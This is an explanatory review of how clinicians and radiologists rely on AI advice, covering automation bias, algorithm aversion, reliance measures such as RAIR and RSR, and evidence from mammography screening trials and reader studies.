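# AI advice and expert judgement in medicine: when it improves the decisions of clinicians and embryologists, and when it leads to overreliance

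## How AI advice enters a clinical decision and how reliance is measured

Decision support software gives a clinician a recommendation, score or warning about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Some programs score mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer. Others rank IVF embryos at the blastocyst stage, about five or six days old, when clinics usually choose one for transfer. Some embryo programs estimate the chance that an embryo is euploid, meaning it has the normal number of chromosomes. An embryo with an abnormal number is aneuploid. Doctors also question large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

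Hospitals leave the final decision to a person partly because someone has to be accountable for it, and partly because they hope for complementary performance, in which the expert and the AI together do better than either alone. This hope is reasonable because people and programs tend to make different mistakes, but it depends on the expert being able to tell, for each patient, which answer to accept when the two disagree.

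### One mammogram and a score of 2

AI programs such as ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara score mammograms from 1 to 10, with 10 for the most suspicious. Suppose a radiologist in a breast screening programme notices a slight distortion in the tissue and is inclined to recall the woman for further tests, but the score is 2. The radiologist looks again, decides that the distortion is only overlapping tissue, and clears the examination. If the woman has a tumour, this is overreliance, because the radiologist followed wrong advice when her own first judgement was right.

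The next mammogram looks clean to the radiologist, but the program gives it a score of 10. The program has given high scores to harmless calcifications all morning, so she clears this examination too. If the patient has a tumour, the error is underreliance, because the radiologist rejected AI advice when it was right and her own judgement was wrong.

Low AI scores in breast screening are nearly always right, so a radiologist who always believed them would get little practice at spotting the exceptions. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) analysed 13,896 examinations with an AI system of that time. Of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 92.7% had a score of 10 and only 15 had a score between 1 and 5. Of the 305 interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds, 74 had a score of 5 or less.

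In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiological societies warned of both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject it. Overreliance and underreliance, by contrast, describe what happened in a single case. Even a radiologist with neither bias will sometimes do both, because the evidence available to her is sometimes misleading. Researchers also distinguish commission errors, made by following wrong advice (such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false alarm), from omission errors, made by missing a problem that the machine did not flag (such as a tumour).

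The quality of the reading itself is measured by sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom a reader recalls, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. A reader who trusts low AI scores too much misses cancers, which lowers sensitivity, and one who trusts high scores too much recalls healthy women, which lowers specificity. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, reports that in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of Transpara, AI support came with a 6.7% increase in sensitivity at a specificity of 98.5%. At that specificity, radiologists recall 15 of every 1,000 healthy women, more than twice the number of cancers that 1,000 screenings usually find.

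### Where the advice comes in

AI output can reach the expert at several points in the work, and the timing determines what she knows when she decides.

The AI's advice is often on the screen from the start, so the radiologist sees the image, the patient's history, the score and perhaps a marked region all at once. She has not formed an opinion before seeing the score, and nobody can reconstruct one afterwards. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 experiment, identifies this arrangement as the one in which radiologist and program interact most, and recommends adequate testing before clinics adopt it.

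Software can instead hold the advice back until the expert has recorded a first answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes the user think before accepting advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes an example, the "safety net" in the German mammography system Vara MG. The radiologist reads the mammogram first. If she calls it unsuspicious and the model rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked, and she must accept or reject it. Between July 2021 and February 2023, at least one radiologist used the system for each of 260,739 women. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations and radiologists accepted it in 1,077; 204 of those women had breast cancer. The safety net can prevent a missed cancer, but it does not warn a radiologist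 who is about to recall a healthy woman.

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and AI can replace one of them or serve as an extra reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) summarises, the radiologists did not see the AI result, so it could not influence their individual readings. Examinations with an AI risk score above a set threshold went to the consensus conference, the meeting that settles doubtful cases, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The problem of reliance arises instead at the conference, where radiologists have to decide what to do about a case that only the software flagged.

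A program can also sort the examinations before any radiologist opens them. In MASAI, Transpara sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. A radiologist who knows how the software sorted a case knows something about the patient before she looks at the image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that a worklist enriched with cancers may shift a reader's threshold without her noticing. A worklist of supposedly harmless cases may instead lead to omission errors. Vara MG tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in advance, and Eisemann and colleagues measured a median reading time of 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for unclassified ones. Easy images take less time anyway, so the gap does not prove that radiologists looked less carefully, but the tag probably had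 some influence. The "first" reading before a safety-net alert is also not wholly independent, because the radiologist can infer from a missing tag that the software did not rate the examination among the least suspicious.

When doctors can consult an LLM at will, they decide whether to ask, what to type in and when to stop asking. The model works from the doctor's summary of the patient, so it never receives a finding that the doctor overlooked. A doctor who is confidently wrong may not ask at all. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that an LLM's fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than its answer warrants, though the reviewed studies had not tested this directly.

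### Two rates and a formula

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) took their measure of reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* from psychological research on human advisers. A person makes a decision, receives the AI's advice, and decides again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because when a person keeps an answer the AI also gave, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. They calculated two rates from the other four.

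Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the expert switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the expert was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the expert kept their original answer, counting only cases where the expert was first right and the AI was wrong. A RAIR below 1 indicates underreliance, and an RSR below 1 indicates overreliance.

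Neither rate means much alone. Someone who always adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does has the reverse. If a person follows the AI at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, the two rates add up to 1, so only a sum above 1 indicates an ability to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the framework with an experiment in which 200 people online sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates add up to only 1.01. Participants kept their first answer about seven times in ten whether the AI was right or wrong, so the high RSR seems to reflect a general reluctance to change answers more than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

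From the two rates one can work out how often the pair will be right in the end:

final accuracy = P(both right) + RAIR × P(only AI right) + RSR × P(only expert right)

Here P is the share of all cases. The formula assumes that experts always keep an answer the AI agrees with and that, when the AI disagrees, they settle on either their own answer or the AI's. The second assumption always holds for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a woman, but a disagreement about a diagnosis may lead a doctor to a third answer. The assumptions are rough but usable. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for 46 physicians, whose RAIR and RSR were both close to 0.65. With those counts, the formula predicts 614 correct final answers out of 736, and the physicians gave 608.

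In an invented example, an expert whose RAIR and RSR are both 0.65 assesses 100 patients of the kind the developers trained the AI on. The expert and the AI are both right about 65 patients, only the AI is right about 20, only the expert is right about 10, and both are wrong about 5. Later, the clinic begins to see a new group of patients, on whom the AI does badly but the expert does as well as before.

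| Per 100 patients | Familiar patients | New patient group |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 30 |
| Only AI right | 20 | 10 |
| Only expert right | 10 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Expert alone | 75 | 75 |
| AI alone | 85 | 40 |
| Expert with AI (RAIR and RSR 0.65) | 84.5 | 65.75 |
| Perfect choice between the two | 95 | 85 |

With familiar patients, the expert adopts 13 of the 20 answers that only the AI got right and keeps 6.5 of the 10 that only she got right, so the pair scores 65 + 13 + 6.5 = 84.5. This is 9.5 points better than the expert alone but half a point worse than the AI alone, just short of complementary performance. In the new group, the same behaviour gives a score of 30 + 6.5 + 29.25 = 65.75, which is worse than the expert would have scored alone.

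The expert is equally skilled in both columns and treats the advice the same way, but this behaviour helps with a good system and harms with a bad one. Advice improves on her unaided decisions as long as the errors it leads her to correct (RAIR times the number of cases only the AI gets right) outnumber the right answers it leads her to abandon (1 minus RSR, times the number of cases only she gets right). With RAIR and RSR both at 0.65, advice helps as long as there are fewer than about 1.86 cases that only she gets right for every case that only the AI gets right. This ratio is 0.5 with familiar patients and 4.5 in the new group. A department that monitored its software could notice a warning sign even before anybody knew the true diagnoses, because disagreements between the expert and the AI rise from 30 to 55 in every 100 patients.

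Real experts will not reach the perfect score of 95. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic AI errors, which follow a pattern that a person can learn, from random ones, which nobody can pick out. If all of an AI's errors were random, the sensible policy would be to always follow either the AI or the expert, whichever is better on average.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it correctly. A person can fall short of this ideal by following the AI too often or too seldom overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. They object to the habit of calling reliance appropriate whenever the AI turns out to have been right. If a program is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of image, an expert who is right much less often should follow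 it, and her decision to do so is still sound in the tenth case, when the program is wrong.

Their method, applied to the familiar patients with perfect choice as the ideal, splits the shortfall of 10.5 points into two parts. The expert follows the AI in 16.5 of 30 disagreements, or 55%. If she had followed it equally often but only when it was right, the pair would have scored 91.5. She therefore loses 3.5 points by following the AI too seldom and 7 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling her how accurate the AI is may be enough to recover the 3.5 points, but to recover the 7 she needs help in judging individual cases. The example also shows why reducing overreliance and raising accuracy are separate aims. If the expert always followed the AI, her errors of overreliance would rise from 3.5 to 10, but the score would still rise from 84.5 to 85.

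### Why agreement, trust and average accuracy mislead

Most common measures are simpler than RAIR and RSR, and they miss overreliance for different reasons. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice.

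An expert may agree with the AI because she relied on it or because she had already reached the same answer, so agreement alone does not measure reliance. In the invented example, the expert's final answer to a yes-or-no question matches the AI's for 86.5% of the familiar patients and 67.25% of the new ones, although she treats advice the same way in both groups. Counting only agreement with wrong advice does not solve the problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with residents in breast imaging, scored an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. By that rule, the expert shows automation bias in 8.5 of the 15 familiar cases where the AI is wrong, but in 5 of those 8.5 she had made the same mistake before receiving any advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats cases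 of initial agreement as no evidence about reliance.

The number of changed answers is a slightly better measure because it requires an initial answer to compare with the final one. But it counts changes from wrong to right together with changes from right to wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same criticism of "weight of advice", which measures how far people move a numerical estimate towards the AI's but not whether that reliance was warranted.

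Stated trust is an attitude, and people often act against their attitudes. A tired doctor may follow a program she distrusts because she doesn't have the ten minutes it takes to check. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reports of their reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the advice they followed was good or bad. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while average trust hardly changed (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale).

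Average accuracy is the measure that patients care about most, and 16 of the 22 experiments reported it, but it can be similar for experts who rely on the AI very differently. With the familiar patients, an expert who follows the AI blindly scores 85 and has an RSR of 0, while an expert who weighs each disagreement scores 84.5 and has an RSR of 0.65. Their accuracy differs clearly only with the new patients, when the blind follower drops to 40. Schoeffer and colleagues construct a similar case, in which two ways of explaining the AI's advice both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, one by making people follow 30% of recommendations and the other by making them follow 90%. Accuracy is even less informative for rare diseases. In the German screening programme that Eisemann and colleagues studied, doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women, so a reader who called every mammogram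 normal would be more than 99% accurate but would miss every cancer.

RAIR and RSR don't measure how agreement with the AI affects the expert's confidence, which may matter. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who changed only their confidence after seeing the AI output mostly gave greater trust in the AI as the reason, which suggests that the output reassured them rather than prompting them to look at the image again. Both rates also require a recorded first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such step, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. Experiments that record a first answer may therefore make experts look more independent than they are in a clinic where the AI score is on the screen from the start.

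### What each kind of study can show

Theory, like the formula above, shows what follows from given rates but cannot supply them. Pooled reviews can easily combine studies that are too different to average. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) calculated an average effect on cancer detection from three prospective trials but advised readers not to use it because the trials addressed different questions.

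Laboratory experiments are well suited to measuring RAIR and RSR because the investigators know the correct answer and can record a first answer. In a reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of images with and without AI; in a vignette study, they judge written patient cases. But these experiments are artificial. Measuring RSR requires wrong advice, and investigators often supply a lot of it. In the mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses at greatest length, 12 of 40 test suggestions were wrong and none came from a real AI product. Many experiments also test only novices, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

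Trials in practice compare whole ways of working. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the MASAI trial's results for women under AI-supported screening and under standard double reading. These results cannot show how much of a difference came from the sorting and how much from the advice. Routine records cover more patients, but clinicians choose when to use the software. In the German study, radiologists made that choice for each examination, and the program rated 59.4% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, against 53.3% in the control group, so the researchers had to correct for the difference statistically. For many rejected warnings, records also don't show whether the warning was correct, because a woman has no immediate follow-up test when one radiologist dismisses the alert and a second sees nothing either.

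Studies of skill over time look for deskilling, a loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automation. Researchers must measure how clinicians perform without AI before and after that period, and rule out the effects of other changes during it, which is difficult. Surveys record what clinicians say about AI, and mock trials test how lay jurors would assign blame when a doctor has followed or ignored its advice. Neither measures reliance, but both bear on what the law and the professions expect of meaningful oversight. Meaningful oversight is review by a person who has the information, time, skill and authority to detect and correct the machine's errors, and who does so at a measurable rate.

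## Why experts follow bad advice and ignore good advice

Two radiologists with the same RSR may have gone wrong for different reasons. One may have barely looked at the image, while the other looked closely but only for signs that the AI was right. Psychologists have several explanations for such errors, many of them from research on pilots and other people who supervise automated systems. Which explanation applies matters in practice, because a shorter worklist would help a radiologist who has too little attention to give each image but would do little for one who misjudges how reliable the AI is.

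### Attention and effort

Researchers long studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and proposes a single model based on attention. A clinician has several things to attend to at once, and a program that has been right many times in a row seems to need the least attention, so she gives more to the telephone, the worklist and the difficult patient. She may still look at the image, but she takes in less of it, and when the program is wrong she overlooks the evidence against it.

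In the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people became complacent when they had several tasks and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) states that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, when they have several things to do at once, and at the end of a shift.

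Inattention does more harm when a program gives no advice than when it gives wrong advice, because wrong advice at least gives the clinician a claim to test. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people work with an aid that functioned correctly, then studied its first failure, which was either wrong advice or missing advice. They associated wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency.

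According to the effort account, people check advice when the benefit of checking is large relative to the effort. The benefit is the chance that the advice is wrong, times the chance that a check would reveal the error, times the harm that the correction would prevent. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with the label in seconds. To check a program's finding that a mammogram is normal, a radiologist has to read the mammogram, which is the work she hoped to avoid. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, describes accepting an automated answer as the cognitive path of least resistance. It cites a study of programs that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

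Errors should increase with the number of competing tasks if the problem is attention, and with the difficulty of checking advice, even during a single task, if the problem is effort. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) compared these explanations across 40 studies, only six of them from health care. They found automation bias in people who had a single task, typically a diagnosis, and whose advice was hard to verify. Competing tasks may therefore make the bias worse, but they aren't necessary for it.

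*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), by some of the same researchers, reports an experiment in which medical students prescribed drugs with simulated decision support. Wrong support led to both omission and commission errors, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made a difference. Perhaps the extra load was too light to matter, or the students had decided how far to trust the system before they met the harder cases.

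### Anchoring and weighting

A clinician can also work hard and still go wrong, because an early answer narrows the search for alternatives. Suppose a program suggests pneumonia for a breathless patient. The doctor looks for signs of pneumonia and finds a cough and a shadow on the X-ray. Both would also fit heart failure, but she takes them as confirmation and stops before considering it. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2026), a critical review, raises the concern that when a program interprets fetal heart traces, a clinician who fixates on its recommendation may suppress doubts she would have had on her own.

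Anchoring would explain why wrong advice can leave doctors more confident. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The increase in confidence was unjustified in about a third of cases.

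Clinicians can also anchor on their own first answer and rely too little on the AI. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI output together than when they made a diagnosis first. One possible reason is that clinicians are reluctant to revise a diagnosis. Requiring a diagnosis first, a form of cognitive forcing, may therefore make clinicians less likely to anchor on the AI's answer but more likely to anchor on their own.

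On the weighting account, experts misjudge how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. Suppose that in some group of women, 1 in 100 has breast cancer. A radiologist notices a distortion that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, so her estimate should rise from 1% to about 9%. The program then flags the same breast, and its flags are also ten times as common in women with cancer. If the program is responding to an independent feature, such as a faint cluster of calcifications, she should multiply the two ratios, which raises her estimate to about 50%. If it is responding only to the distortion, the flag adds no information and her estimate should stay at about 9%.

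Suppose a radiologist sees a distortion in an image that the AI has also flagged. The flag may be a response to the same distortion or to something else, and looking at the image for longer won't tell her which. She relies on the AI too much if she counts the same distortion twice, and too little if she wrongly assumes that the flag only repeats what she saw. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own information and also ignored the overlap between the two.

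### Rare errors and rational reliance

All these problems are worse when errors are rare. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and a program flags the mammograms of 90% of them and 5% of the other women. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see about 275 flags, about 90% of them false alarms. The other 4,725 mammograms will have no flag, but three will be from women with cancer. If she spent an extra minute on every unflagged mammogram and found half of the missed cancers that way, she would work about 79 extra hours a year to find one or two. That might be worthwhile for a screening programme, but she would find nothing in nearly all of the mammograms she spent longer on.

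She would also learn little from her mistakes. Follow-up tests soon expose a false alarm, but a missed cancer may come to light only months or years later, and she may never hear about it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and this difference in feedback may be part of the reason. The paper adds that a usually reliable program may be given a kind of image that was absent from its training data and still confidently report a low risk of malignancy. A busy clinician then has no obvious reason to doubt it.

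A commission error isn't always a sign of automation bias. Guo and colleagues point out that an expert can be right to follow an AI that is usually more accurate than she is, even if its advice turns out to be wrong. She shows automation bias if she skips a check worth making or disregards contrary evidence in plain view.

An expert who follows bad advice makes the same error whether her reliance on it was rational or biased. To tell which it was, an investigator has to know what she could have known, such as whether the image contained a recognisable sign that the advice was wrong and how long it would have taken to find. It also helps to see whether she follows the program less after learning that its performance has declined, as a rational follower would. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) cites an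 argument by Hullman and colleagues that many experiments cannot show bias, because even an ideally rational participant could not have identified the correct answer from the information supplied.

But rational reliance can still defeat the purpose of having a human reviewer. A radiologist employed to catch the program's mistakes doesn't protect the hospital against them if she follows the program every time, however sound her reasons.

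### Algorithm aversion

People also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this tendency "algorithm aversion". They asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, often their own, and paid them for accuracy. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Their 2018 follow-up found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

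Aversion is most likely, then, when the program's errors are easy to see, while automation bias is more likely when they are hidden and the clinician has little time or independent evidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites findings by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is strongest in ambiguous or rare conditions, under time pressure, and with interfaces that encourage acceptance by default.

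The radiologist with 5,000 mammograms works under both sets of conditions. She sees about 250 false alarms a year and may never hear about the three missed cancers, so she may come to dismiss flags too readily and trust clean results too much. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, notes that automation bias and underreliance coexist in the same clinical environment. Measuring only average trust would hide this, because the two tendencies partly cancel out.

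In the experiment *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and primary care physicians received advice on middle-ear disease attributed to an AI that did not exist. The researchers calculated an index of automation bias, which is above 1 when the advice leads clinicians to the wrong diagnosis. They also calculated an index of harmful aversion, which is above 1 when clinicians keep their wrong answers despite correct advice.

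| Clinical experience | Automation bias | Harmful aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 0.68 |

Experienced doctors scored lower on both automation bias and aversion, which suggests that they were better at telling good advice from bad. Stubbornness alone would have lowered their automation bias but raised their aversion. However, *MDEF-AI* cites evidence that expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias in routine tasks, where experts may see little reason to use their expertise.

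### How often clinicians switch to wrong advice

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) is the best-known review of the subject with a focus on health care, but it is now old. It screened 13,821 papers from several fields and included 74. In its pooled results on clinical decision support, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The rate of automation bias depended on the user's cognitive style, the task, the working environment and the design of the software. Possible remedies included training, emphasising the user's accountability, and presenting information instead of a recommendation.

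*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an early study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. The 6% is a share of all cases, so the rate of overreliance could be much higher. If the clinician was right and the system wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and she switched in 6 of them, her RSR was only 0.4. The electrocardiogram study counted only cases in which the program was wrong, so its figure of a quarter is closer to a true rate of overreliance and can't be compared directly with the 6%.

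Newer reviews cover far more AI systems but have not solved this measurement problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, found 140 empirical studies from January 2015 to October 2025, mostly on diagnostic interpretation, and noted that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently across types of task. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), started from the observation that AI sometimes improves clinicians' decisions and sometimes doesn't, often for unclear reasons. A single rate of harmful switching pooled from such different studies would mean little.

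### Pooled results on people working with AI

Final performance is easier to combine across studies than reliance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, all of which reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. It expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

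Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They found signs of publication bias in the first comparison but not in the second, so the true benefit over people alone may be smaller than 0.64.

When people chose between options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), but that average came from only 34 of the 370 measured effects and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was still significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea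 and the AI doing the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each answered the whole question, and the person then chose between the answers.

Who was better alone made an even larger difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. In classifying bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so the advice helped, but they would have done better still by always following it.

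Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A reluctance to change answers could produce the same pattern. By the earlier formula, a person with a RAIR of 0.4 and an RSR of 0.9 would do better with the AI than either would alone if, for every 100 cases that only the AI gets right, there are between 67 and 400 that only she gets right. She is more accurate than the AI in most of that range (anywhere above 100), so the combination would succeed mainly when the human is stronger, even if her ability to judge advice never changed.

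For clinicians, these averages are only a rough guide. Vaccaro and colleagues mention doctors among the participants but give no separate result for medicine, and paid online workers supplied 164 of the 370 effects. A hospital that must leave the final decision to a doctor also cannot use the AI alone, even when it outperforms the doctor, so the relevant comparison there is between doctors with and without AI. Liu and colleagues' 52 clinical studies nevertheless show a similar pattern. AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, perhaps because they made more errors that the AI could correct.

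Berger and colleagues think that the average is too pessimistic because most participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, and only 10 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. Conditions with both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice tended towards a positive result (*g* = 0.30, with a credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48), while those with explanations but no feedback were clearly negative (*g* = −0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the gap. If feedback is the reason, screening radiologists are unlikely to benefit much, because they never find out whether they were right about most of the women they clear.

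LLMs may change whether the doctor or the AI is the stronger diagnostician. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI models reached a pooled accuracy of 52.1%. Expert physicians scored 15.8% higher, and non-experts scored about the same as the models. Those models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are now old. If newer models outperform most doctors at a diagnostic task, then based on the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, we would expect AI help to improve doctors' decisions more, but also more doctors with AI help to do worse than the model alone.

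There is still little pooled evidence on clinicians who work with LLMs. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Only two allowed a pooled estimate of diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. In those two, clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the true effect could be a large harm or a large benefit. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed an average improvement of 4.88 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 9.12. The prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new setting, ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians with the LLM did not always outperform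 it. The LLMs improved the quality of clinical documentation, a creative task in Vaccaro and colleagues' sense, but factual error rates in the documentation remained at about 26–36%.

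## Reading experiments with medical images

The pooled averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. A reader study can separate them if there is a reliable answer for each image. For a skin lesion, the answer usually comes from a pathologist who examined the tissue. Many findings on a chest X-ray have no such test, so investigators use the joint opinion of several experts.

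In some experiments, clinicians assess each image without AI, see the AI output, and then answer again. In others, they read every image both with and without AI, some weeks apart so that they forget the images. A third design leaves out the unaided reading and compares answers given after correct advice with answers given after wrong advice. This saves the clinicians time, but researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR without a first answer.

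A good program may make only a handful of mistakes on 50 images, so investigators often plant some.

### Planted errors

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 readers from 41 countries, over half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Their program, a ResNet34 image classifier, correctly diagnosed 80.3% of the images in a public test set. Readers gave a diagnosis, saw one of several forms of support, and answered again. When they saw the program's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Their accuracy did not improve when they saw a single probability of malignancy or similar images with known diagnoses.

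In a second experiment, with 155 readers, the investigators swapped some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. Each set had seven images with the program's real output, two with the swapped output, and eight from a study in which patients had photographed their own skin. The median reader gained 9.5 percentage points in accuracy with the real output and lost 6.3 with the swapped output. Experts also became less accurate with the swapped output.

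A program's real errors may be more persuasive than these artificial ones. Tschandl and colleagues swapped the probabilities only where the program had been right, so many of the lesions were probably easy to diagnose, and a diagnosis picked at random can look absurd. Programs tend to make real mistakes on ambiguous lesions, which readers are unsure about.

The mix of lesions was also unusual. In the first experiment, each batch of 28 images contained four of each diagnosis, so 12 were cancers or precancerous growths. The investigators had also excluded lesions with ambiguous pathology reports. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026), a commentary on skin imaging, objects that a reader study starts with lesions that somebody has already selected, cropped and confirmed. The program was less accurate on the patients' own photographs, naming the right diagnosis for 53.9% of them, compared with 76.2%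 of the standard images.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether it matters who gives the advice. They sent eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI and others as coming from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

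The radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but the label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. Of the radiologists, 28% were wrong on both cases with wrong advice and 28% were right on both. Of the other physicians, 42% were wrong on both and 17% were right on both. These shares imply that radiologists were right in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38%.

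Two of the X-rays that physicians read much more accurately with right advice than with wrong advice showed abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often forget to look. These physicians may not have checked there even without advice. They were also less confident when they followed wrong advice, so some seem to have had doubts but not acted on them.
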